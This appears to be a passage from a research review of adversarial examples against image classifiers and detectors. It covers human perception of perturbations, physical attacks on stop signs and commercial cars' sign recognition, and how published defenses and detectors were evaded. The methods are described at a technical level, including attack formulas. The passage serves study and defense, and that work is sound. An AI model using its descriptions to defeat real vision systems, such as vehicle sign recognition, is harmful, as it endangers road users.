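Agreement also depended on the picture. For the same ten categories, people agreed with the machine well above chance on the patterns other participants had picked as the best likenesses, and below chance on the worst. With newly made static images and three to choose from, they did no better than chance on any image. Pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks were no easier to decipher when the alternatives looked similar.

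These experiments show that the first results do not generalize, but their lowest figures underestimate typical agreement because the researchers deliberately chose difficult labels or unconvincing pictures. It seems that people can often tell which labels are plausible but can rarely identify the one the network chose.

Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that this ability extends to the faintest perturbations. For example, they did not expect people to see a gibbon in the famous image of a panda that a network calls a gibbon after tiny changes to every pixel. They argued that such cases may reflect the limits of the eye or the screen rather than a difference in how people recognize objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight cannot be the main reason, since networks are also fooled by changes of colour or pose that anyone can see.

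### Small perturbations without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues ran three experiments on the faint perturbations that Zhou and Firestone had left out, with perturbations limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. In an ordinary classification task, the visible object would determine almost every answer. The researchers therefore showed two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so only the perturbations could favor one over the other, and chance was 50%.

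| Participants | The two versions of a photograph | Bias above chance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat perturbed to look more or less like a cat to the networks | 3–5 points |
| 396 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", or with the same perturbation mirrored | 5–7 points |
| 389 | Another object perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 5–7 points |

"Cat" and "truck" stand for several classes here. Each of the first two experiments has a possible flaw. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more like a cat just by sharpening the picture. In the mirrored comparison, people might have chosen whichever version looked more distorted, although a further test found no sign that they did.

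The third experiment is the most convincing because participants answered two different questions about the same pair of images. Someone who always preferred the sharper or more distorted version would choose it both times. Participants instead tended to choose one version when asked about cats and the other when asked about trucks. The pictures showed neither cats nor trucks, so the questions were strange, which may have added some random variation to the answers.

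The effect was detectable even when perturbations were limited to 2 grey levels. At that limit, people in the third experiment chose the version that matched the perturbation on 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%, more than ten times as far above chance. Inattention can explain only a little of this gap.

People also made few mistakes when naming the object in a single perturbed image, even with a budget of 16, so they were not misled in the way networks are. A perturbation that can change a network's answer only shifted people's preference between two versions of a picture, neither of which showed the object in question.

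### Why a shared response does not mean a shared mechanism

Even a bias of two points is hard to reconcile with the idea that perturbations contain only the noise of a particular model. Such noise might distract people or hide details, but it should not make a picture look more like a cat when the attack aimed at "cat" and more like a truck when it aimed at "truck". An experiment with hundreds of participants can detect a systematic effect that is far too weak to matter for any one answer.

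This conclusion applies to the kind of perturbation the researchers used. They attacked several networks together, which favors patterns the networks share. Model-specific adversarial examples from other experiments could still be meaningless to people.

The bias also does not show that people and networks process images in the same way, since two systems can respond to the same pattern by different means. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the visual cortex, with those from vision transformers, whose design does not. Both kinds biased people, and when 396 participants compared them directly, they more often chose the transformers' version as the better likeness. The researchers concluded that the overlap comes mainly from statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to.

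Perturbations from adversarially trained networks can have much larger effects on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed altered photographs for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, who chose among nine animal categories. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. This is consistent with the small biases in the paired comparisons, because people could still see the original animal and use it to answer.

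A budget of 30 corresponds to about 20 grey levels per value if spread evenly over these images, and an attack can concentrate it where it has the most effect. Such a perturbation may add recognizable parts of another animal, in which case it is debatable whether a person who names that animal has made a mistake. But size alone does not explain the result, because blending in a photograph of the target category within the same budget did not shift people's answers. Perturbations also had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a comparable robust network.

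*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that some images made with common attacks also fool people, so the labels used to score networks on those images no longer match what people see.

Two newer studies generated images from scratch instead of slightly altering existing ones. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studied how people's answers vary, collecting 116,715 responses from 246 people to digits generated to be ambiguous. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreements between people and adversarially trained networks. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that each made two such networks favor different labels. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, with ten judging each picture.

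On the pictures designed to target them, the four networks matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The networks' average had to be close to 50%, because each picture targeted two networks and any answer that matched one contradicted the other. The more informative result is that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

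Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near natural images, so it gives no direct guidance on where the boundaries between categories should lie farther away.

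## Tests with printed images, objects and commercial systems

Researchers put printed adversarial images, and later solid objects, in front of a camera to test whether adversarial examples work only as digital files.

### Photographs of printed pages

Kurakin and colleagues printed original and altered ImageNet photographs in pairs on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight in front of them in normal indoor light. They gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3, the network they had used to make the perturbations. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive printing and photographing.

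They compared FGSM with two attacks that take repeated small steps. One of these raises the loss for the correct label, as FGSM does. The other pushes the network toward the label to which it assigned the lowest probability, so a dog might be labeled an airplane. They tested each attack and budget on 102 photographs chosen at random and on 102 selected because the network had labeled the original correctly and the altered file wrongly, with at least 80% confidence.

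The table shows the share of images that the network misclassified after printing. For random photographs, the figures include only images whose digital versions the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, so they equal one minus the destruction rate.

| Attack | Budget | Random, altered | Selected, altered | Selected, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16/255 | 87.5% | 94.9% | 18.2% |
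| FGSM | 2/255 | 38.9% | 50.5% | 11.1% |
| Repeated steps | 16/255 | 59.6% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Repeated steps | 2/255 | 28.3% | 19.2% | 6.1% |
| Least likely label | 16/255 | 27.8% | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| Least likely label | 2/255 | 17.9% | 6.9% | 7.8% |

The last column gives the control results, for photographs of unaltered images. With a budget of 16/255, the network misclassified 95% of the FGSM photographs and 18% of their unaltered counterparts. Even with a budget of 2/255, the gap was 39 percentage points. This is strong evidence that adversarial examples can still work after being printed and photographed.

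With the least-likely-label attack at 2/255, however, the network made no more errors on the altered photographs than on the unaltered ones, so printing had removed the whole effect. Graese and colleagues concluded in the same year that capturing an image undoes most of an attack, which therefore held for some attacks but not others.

The attacks that work best on digital files survive printing least well. The repeated-step attack was less successful on paper when the test used only images that the network had misclassified with high confidence before printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that this attack often reaches high confidence through fine adjustments that printing destroys. Repeated small steps had a similar drawback in the transfer experiments, where they fooled the source model more often than FGSM did but fooled other networks less often.

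In simulations with a budget of 16/255, changing the brightness or contrast restored the correct label for fewer than 5% of the images made with FGSM or repeated steps, and for fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which all affect fine detail, restored it for up to 80–90% of the images made with repeated-step attacks.

Some of the prints also fooled a phone app that used a different model, but this was a demonstration without error rates. The main limitation is that the method seems to work only when the print is right in front of the camera, with little variation in distance, angle or light, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes.

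### Stop signs seen from a moving car

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera captures the sign at many distances and from several angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this variation makes physical adversarial examples mostly harmless. They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which locates and labels the objects in a scene, while a classifier only labels the whole picture.

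They printed 100 cropped photographs of stop signs, each in one unaltered and three altered versions, and photographed the prints from two distances. The prints were much smaller than real signs, so these distances correspond to several metres on the road. The table shows how often YOLO detected a stop sign.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
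| Repeated steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS (the 2013 attack) | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks cut the detection rate by about half at close range, but none reduced it noticeably at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues inferred that each perturbation works only within a narrow range of distances. They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windshield. YOLO rarely made a mistake. In the clearest case, it labelled an altered sign a sports ball for two frames. A car that took a majority vote over many frames would ignore such errors.

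The paper's weakness is that the researchers computed every perturbation for one fixed view. Their results show that existing attacks did not work reliably with a moving camera, but do not rule out a better attack that would. Greater distance also did not always help the detector. When the researchers computed FGSM perturbations on a traffic-sign classifier instead, the detection rate from 1.5 metres fell from 30% to 7%, a larger relative drop than at close range. They suggest that these perturbations were coarser and so remained visible from farther away.

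Lu and colleagues were more cautious in the paper's text than in its title. They asked whether anyone could construct examples that stay adversarial under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be reduced to "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered that question by making the variation part of the attack. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss for a wrong label $l$ on a single altered image $x'$. Their method lowers the average over a chosen distribution $T$ of random transformations $t$, such as rotating, resizing or darkening the image:

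$$\min_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\,\text{loss}_f(t(x'),\,l)+\lambda\,d(t(x'),\,t(x))\,\big].$$

Here $d$ measures the colour difference between the transformed versions of the altered and original images, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a visible change. The program cannot compute the average over every possible transformation, so at each step it draws a new random sample of transformations and follows the gradient averaged over that sample.

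Averaging the loss over views strongly penalizes a perturbation that works from only one angle. Suppose one perturbation gives the label "rifle" a probability of 99% in one of ten views and 1% in the other nine, while another gives it 60% in all ten. The average loss is about 4.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Liu and colleagues had used the same principle in their transfer experiments, with several networks in place of several views.

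For a solid object, the attacker changes only the colours of its surface, and each transformation is a computer rendering of the object from some viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the attacker can easily compute how changing those colours would affect the loss.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and on ten computer models of objects, each with twenty randomly chosen wrong labels. They also had two objects printed in colour, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. The classifier was again Inception v3.

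| Test | Unaltered, correct | Altered, attacker's label | Altered, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, simulated views | 70.0% | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| Objects, simulated views | 68.8% | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100% | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100% | 59% | 10% |

The network labelled the turtle correctly in only 2 of 100 photographs, even though the printer had reproduced the colours inaccurately and the camera captured different pixels each time. Such errors therefore do not always depend on exact pixel values. When the label was not "rifle", it was often something similar, most commonly "revolver", then "holster". Random damage to the picture would be unlikely to produce such labels.

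The turtle did not fully settle the dispute. The simulated views used to design it varied the camera distance only between 2.5 and 3 units, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance in their test. The turtle therefore addresses their doubts about viewing angle better than their main objection, which was about distance. It was also designed to fool a classifier, not a detector that has to find the object first. Only two objects were printed, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about objects in general.

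Athalye and colleagues also found that an adversarial example generally needs a larger change to work across a wider range of views. Some of their altered images looked identical to the originals, but others had noticeable patterns.

### Classifiers and detectors

Around the same time, other researchers attacked a real stop sign with black and white stickers. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that a road-sign classifier assigned the attackers' chosen label to every image taken in the laboratory and to 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the classifier misclassified the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

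In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from this experiment. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They pointed out that the original test had cropped each sign out of the frame and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classification, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself and rarely draws its box in exactly the right place, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box.

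These stickers did not fool these detectors, but the results do not show why, because the attackers had designed the stickers for two small classifiers. The stickers might have failed because detectors are harder to attack, as Lu and colleagues argued, or because the perturbations did not transfer to a different network. Separating the two explanations required an attack designed for a detector.

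Lu and colleagues also pictured adversarial examples as thin bubbles or tubes of wrong answers in the space of images. In that picture, a pattern that stays adversarial as the distance and two viewing angles change would require a continuous three-dimensional sheet of errors, and it was unclear why a network's errors would match the way objects look from different positions. They suspected that close cropping explained the apparent successes. But the turtle succeeded over many angles without such cropping. Such a sheet is less surprising if errors fill broad regions, as the noise and transfer tests suggest they do for many adversarial examples.

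Two months later, members of the same group built the kind of example they had doubted. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) recorded 22 videos while approaching stop signs. They used frames from 12 of them to design a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average score for a stop sign. This is essentially Athalye's averaging method, with real video frames in place of simulated views.

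A tiny change could fool the detector on one image, but fooling it in most video frames required large changes to the sign, even when the researchers penalized large changes. Three patterns worked reliably when the researchers inserted them digitally into video. Once printed and attached to a real sign, two of them fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, by far the most extreme, worked better, though the researchers noted that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have contributed.

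By the end of 2017, the two sides disagreed more about how large and visible the changes had to be than about whether physical adversarial examples existed.

### Changes that anyone can see

In many physical attacks, the attacker doesn't try to hide the change. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Kurakin and colleagues explain that the attackers could change only the pixels on the frames, but could change them by a large amount. Sharif's group designed the pattern using a set of front-facing portraits, so it had to work across several photographs but not from different angles.

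*Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a sticker that works in any scene. With the sticker on a table, a classifier labeled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. Unlike the glasses, the sticker does not have to be tailored to a particular person or object, and an attacker could share the design online for others to print. Athalye and colleagues note that the paper used their averaging method.

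Such attacks show that a camera can pick up a pattern that controls a network's answer. They don't show that the network responds to differences people can't see, which is what Szegedy and colleagues claimed in 2013. The patch is also a less clear example of a wrong answer than the turtle. A classifier that must give one label to a picture with several objects has to choose among them, and the patch is designed to be the most prominent one to the network. The photographs of the turtle contained no rifle, so the label "rifle" was wrong.

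The term "adversarial example" is now used more broadly. Guo and colleagues define physically realizable attacks as those that still work after printing and under different lighting and viewing angles, so a large, colourful patch counts. This definition makes sense for security because a passer-by may notice a sticker on a sign without suspecting an attack. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes a less conspicuous attack, which puts a dotted sticker on the camera instead of changing the objects in the scene.

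*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) studies plain black or white stickers placed in the same position on every road sign. Tests of simpler patterns like these need stricter controls, because covering part of a sign can cause errors on its own. The fair comparison is with an identical sticker placed elsewhere.

Adversarial changes can be nearly invisible and still work in print if the camera moves little. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues with six images and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations no longer fooled the network after printing. When the attack calculated its loss from the network's outputs on photographs of the prints, accuracy on those photographs fell to zero in many cases. The same images performed poorly as attacks in digital form, the reverse of what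 one would expect if adversarial examples worked only as files. Six images are too few to estimate a general success rate. The failure of ordinary FGSM also differs from the 2016 result, so the printer, camera and network probably matter a great deal.

### Traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars

Most of these attackers had full access to the target network. Carmakers do not publish their networks, so attacks on commercial cars usually depend on transfer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. It reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a car's perception system in real driving conditions.

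Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well such results generalize. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from best-selling brands in the United States, whose dashboards display the signs they recognize. They tried to keep the cars from recognizing stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, using the three published attacks that had worked on unseen academic models. None of the original researchers had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. Two of the rebuilt attacks roughly matched their published success rates, and the third exceeded its published rate.

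Wang and colleagues designed each attack using two detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limits, giving 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They ran the tests on the roof of a parking garage, driving past each sign three times.

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both hid a stop sign from the same car on every run. One of the attacks had transferred less than 20% of the time between academic models, so this car was more vulnerable than those results suggested. Another of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle in its original paper but failed on all four cars in these tests.

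Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A car with such a memory needs to recognize a sign only once on its approach, so an attacker has to prevent recognition the whole way. That is harder than defeating the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had imagined in 2017.

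Suppose the approach consists of $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to recognize and remember a sign, and an attack succeeds on stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$. If the stretches are independent, the chance of hiding a real sign and the chance of making the car see a fake one are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% on each, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and faking one works 97% of the time. Averaging over frames, as most earlier studies did, would give 50% for both.

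The difference is also large for the published attacks. On academic detectors that the attackers could fully inspect, the average success rate per frame for hiding a stop sign was between 47.5% and 87.1%. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the rates fell to between 5.2% and 45.1%. For attacks transferred to other academic detectors, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, which is closer to their results in the cars.

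The calculation probably underestimates how well attacks work on real systems because it treats the stretches as independent. A detector that misses a sign at 20 metres is probably more likely to miss it at 15 metres too.

The results for individual cars also fit the explanation poorly.

| Car and sign | Remembers the sign | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
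| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Car 1, the only car without this memory, resisted every attack, and both successful attacks worked on a car that had it. Memory may have helped the other cars resist attacks, but it can't explain why the attacks failed on Car 1. The simplest alternative explanation is that the perturbations did not transfer to that car's network. Wang and colleagues describe memory as only one potential major factor and leave the other causes open because they could not inspect the systems.

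The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, which may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with about 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. By the researchers' formula, the extra time gives the car more chances to recognize the sign.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the traffic-sign systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes all sales by five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands. A brand may also use different systems in different models.

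They also tested only attacks that hide signs. The formula suggests that a car with a memory is much easier to fool with a fake sign than by hiding a real one, so the low success rate in these cars is not evidence that they would resist fake signs.

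## The record of defenses

If adversarial examples came from a shallow quirk of trained networks, a small fix should remove them. Gu and Rigazio tried one such fix in 2014, a cleaning network, but it failed when they attacked it together with the classifier. Many later fixes have also failed. According to RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, researchers have written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it is still unclear which approaches really work.

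### Ten ways to detect an altered image

Most early attempts to make networks label adversarial examples correctly had failed by 2017, so some researchers tried to detect and reject these images instead. A detector can work only if adversarial images differ from ordinary ones in a way the attacker can't avoid.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack not designed to evade the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than previously believed. They then attacked each classifier and its detector together, and evaded all ten.

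Their attack on one detector shows how little this can take. The classifier gives each of $N$ labels a score $F(x)_i$, and a second network gives a score $D(x)$ that is positive when it judges the image to be adversarial. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into a single classifier with one extra label:

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}F(x)_i & \text{for } i\le N,\\ (D(x)+1)\,\max_j F(x)_j & \text{for } i=N+1.\end{cases}$$

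The extra label has the highest score whenever the detector flags the image. An ordinary targeted attack on $G$ that aims for one of the first $N$ labels therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector. On MNIST, this detector caught 98% of the adversarial examples made without taking it into account and none of those made against $G$.

The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations that an attacker with full knowledge needed.

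| What the detector uses | Data | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra label for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A second network that sees the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Disagreement when random units are off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| How typical the inner values are | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| A second network that sees inner values | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

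Two of the detectors forced the attacker to alter images of digits enough that people may begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the most effective detector ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and rejected images for which the output varied. It forced the attacker to distort images about five times as much, but the changes were still invisible.

One detector worked on MNIST only because of an artifact in the dataset. It looked for unusual activity in the directions along which images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the border of the images, where real pixels are almost always zero and typical attacks leave faint traces. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between real and adversarial images.

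Another detector used a general statistical test to compare whole sets of images. Even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the test could not tell the adversarial set from the ordinary one. It used a fast approximation, so a better test might succeed. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property separating adversarial examples from ordinary images. They also concluded that researchers had proposed these detectors without testing them thoroughly.

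### Hiding the gradient without removing the errors

An attack can fail because the model makes no errors within the perturbation budget, or because the attack misses the errors that exist. Most attacks search for errors by following the gradient of the loss. A defense that makes this gradient uninformative can therefore defeat them without removing any errors, an effect known as gradient masking.

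Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that multiplying a network's class scores by a large constant can be enough to make a gradient-based attack fail. This never changes which score is highest, so the network labels every input as before and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But suppose the correct label leads by 2 in a two-class network, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises the lead to 200 and lowers the probability of the wrong label to about $10^{-87}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the computed gradient becomes zero as well, so an attack that follows the gradient never changes the input.

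Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. An attack that used the standard loss left it with 79.67% accuracy, hardly less than its 81.30% on unaltered images. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the gradient useful again. A combination of attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 40.22%. The model's developers had reported a similar figure, 43.17%, but anyone who relied on the standard attack would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

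In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for gradient masking in nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven hid the gradient, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

Some of the defenses pass the image through a step with no useful slope, such as rounding every pixel to a few levels. A small change in the input usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended network as usual but computed the gradient as if the extra step were not there. If the step $g$ changes an image only slightly, so that $g(x)\approx x$, then

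$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx \nabla f \text{ evaluated at } g(x).$$

Each attack step is then slightly wrong, but many steps together still find an error.

Other defenses add randomness, for instance by resizing the image by a random amount before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so attackers average the gradient over many draws, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. A defense can also process the image in a long series of repeated computations, which makes the gradient shrink to almost zero or grow extremely large. Attackers can instead compute the gradient using a simpler approximation of the series.

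| Defense | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Filters that clean the image, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Two defenses came directly from explanations of adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break the linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. PixelDefend uses a model of what real images look like to move each input towards a more probable image nearby, on the theory that adversarial examples mostly lie in regions of low probability.

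The failure of thermometer encoding is only weak evidence against the linear explanation, since the encoded network may still have responded too strongly to many pixels at once. PixelDefend's failure is more informative, because it shows that moving an image towards the distribution a generative model has learned does not reliably remove the error. Athalye and colleagues found images that remained adversarial after PixelDefend had processed them. For a similar defense on MNIST, they also found adversarial examples among the images that its generator could produce, so even a perfect search for the nearest such image would have left them unchanged.

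Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defense is hiding its gradient. One-step attacks may do better than attacks with many steps, or black-box attacks better than white-box ones, when the reverse should be true. Random guessing may also find errors that a gradient attack misses. The original paper on thermometer encoding already reported one of these signs. Examples transferred from another network reduced the defense's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

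### Defenses that had already passed adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is designed after a defense is complete, with full knowledge of how that defense works. Older attacks can't replace it, because they were designed to overcome other obstacles and may fail only because the defense contains a new one. No number of failed attacks can prove that a defense is robust, because a single successful attack would refute the claim.

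Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had withstood adaptive attacks in their original papers, and defeated all of them. They contacted the team behind each defense before publication, and all but one replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

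Some of the original tests had stopped the attack too early. One defense, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the attack's step size, which brought accuracy down to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps reduced accuracy to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, eventually reduced it to zero.

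Another defense was designed to hide its gradient. In each layer it kept only the largest values and set the rest to zero, which made the loss jump with the slightest change to the input. The gradient at any one point was therefore no guide to the wider slope. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. Their attack reduced accuracy from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

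A third defense combined many small networks using an error-correcting code, and its program took logarithms and exponentials in an order that accidentally made the gradient unstable. The paper reported almost 40% accuracy with a budget of 0.5, which should have been a warning. That budget lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so with ten equally common labels no classifier can get more than 10% right. Tramèr and colleagues removed the redundant steps and strengthened the attack, which reduced accuracy at the usual budget from 57% to less than 5%.

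The most informative case for the pocket explanation is a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the scores change much. It was based on the assumption that adversarial examples are less stable under noise than ordinary images, as Tabacof and Valle had found in 2015. It reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until the network gave it the same scores as a real photograph from another class, rather than pushing the wrong label's score as high as possible. The detector then caught only 17% of the altered images. When they also averaged over noise during the attack, it caught none, though it still rejected some ordinary images by mistake. The instability that earlier researchers had measured was therefore partly a product of the attacks they used. An attacker who looks for stable adversarial examples can find them within the same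 budget of 8/255, which would be surprising if the errors filled only tiny regions of the input space.

### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every paper takes time and skill, so Croce and Hein assembled a standard set, AutoAttack, that runs without any adjustment. It combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- Two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, each with a different loss.
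- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that looks for the nearest error.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and uses no gradient at all.

One of the PGD versions uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to prevent the scaling problem. With $z_y$ for the score of the correct label and $z_{(1)}, z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

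Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change this loss, because the factor cancels. PGD with a targeted version of this loss left one CIFAR-10 model with 0% accuracy, while PGD with the standard loss left it with 89.48%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 for 8 of those. For many of the others it was only a few points.

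*RobustBench* bases its ranking on AutoAttack but also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, because new defenses could otherwise become adapted to AutoAttack. The defense that keeps only the largest values shows why both are necessary. AutoAttack left it with 18.5% accuracy, while an attack designed for that defense left it with 0.16%. The two teams may have tested different trained copies, but Tramèr and colleagues also conclude from their thirteen cases that no automatic test can replace an adaptive one. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

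### Adversarial training

One of the two defenses from ICLR 2018 that did not hide their gradients was adversarial training in the form that Madry and colleagues had proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Madry and colleagues looked for weights $\theta$ that give a low loss not on the training images themselves but on the worst altered version of each:

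$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\text{loss}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

The defender looks for weights that minimize (the outer minimum) the highest loss an attacker can cause (the inner maximum). Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with PGD. For each batch of images, it attacks the current network, computes the loss on the altered images, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. With seven attack steps, each adjustment takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

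This procedure requires no unusual layer or random step that could confuse an attacker. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the accuracy reported for Madry and colleagues' model, and measured 47% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Two years later, AutoAttack reduced this to 44.04%. This three-point loss under much stronger attacks is small compared with the losses in the previous tables.

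The table shows how adversarial training and its variants stood in 2020, according to Croce and Hein.

| Data and budget | Model | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Most robust of nine | 98.38% | 93.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust, with extra unlabeled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | More robust of two | 59.23% | 28.42% |
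| ImageNet, 4/255 | The only one tested | 63.4% | 27.6% |

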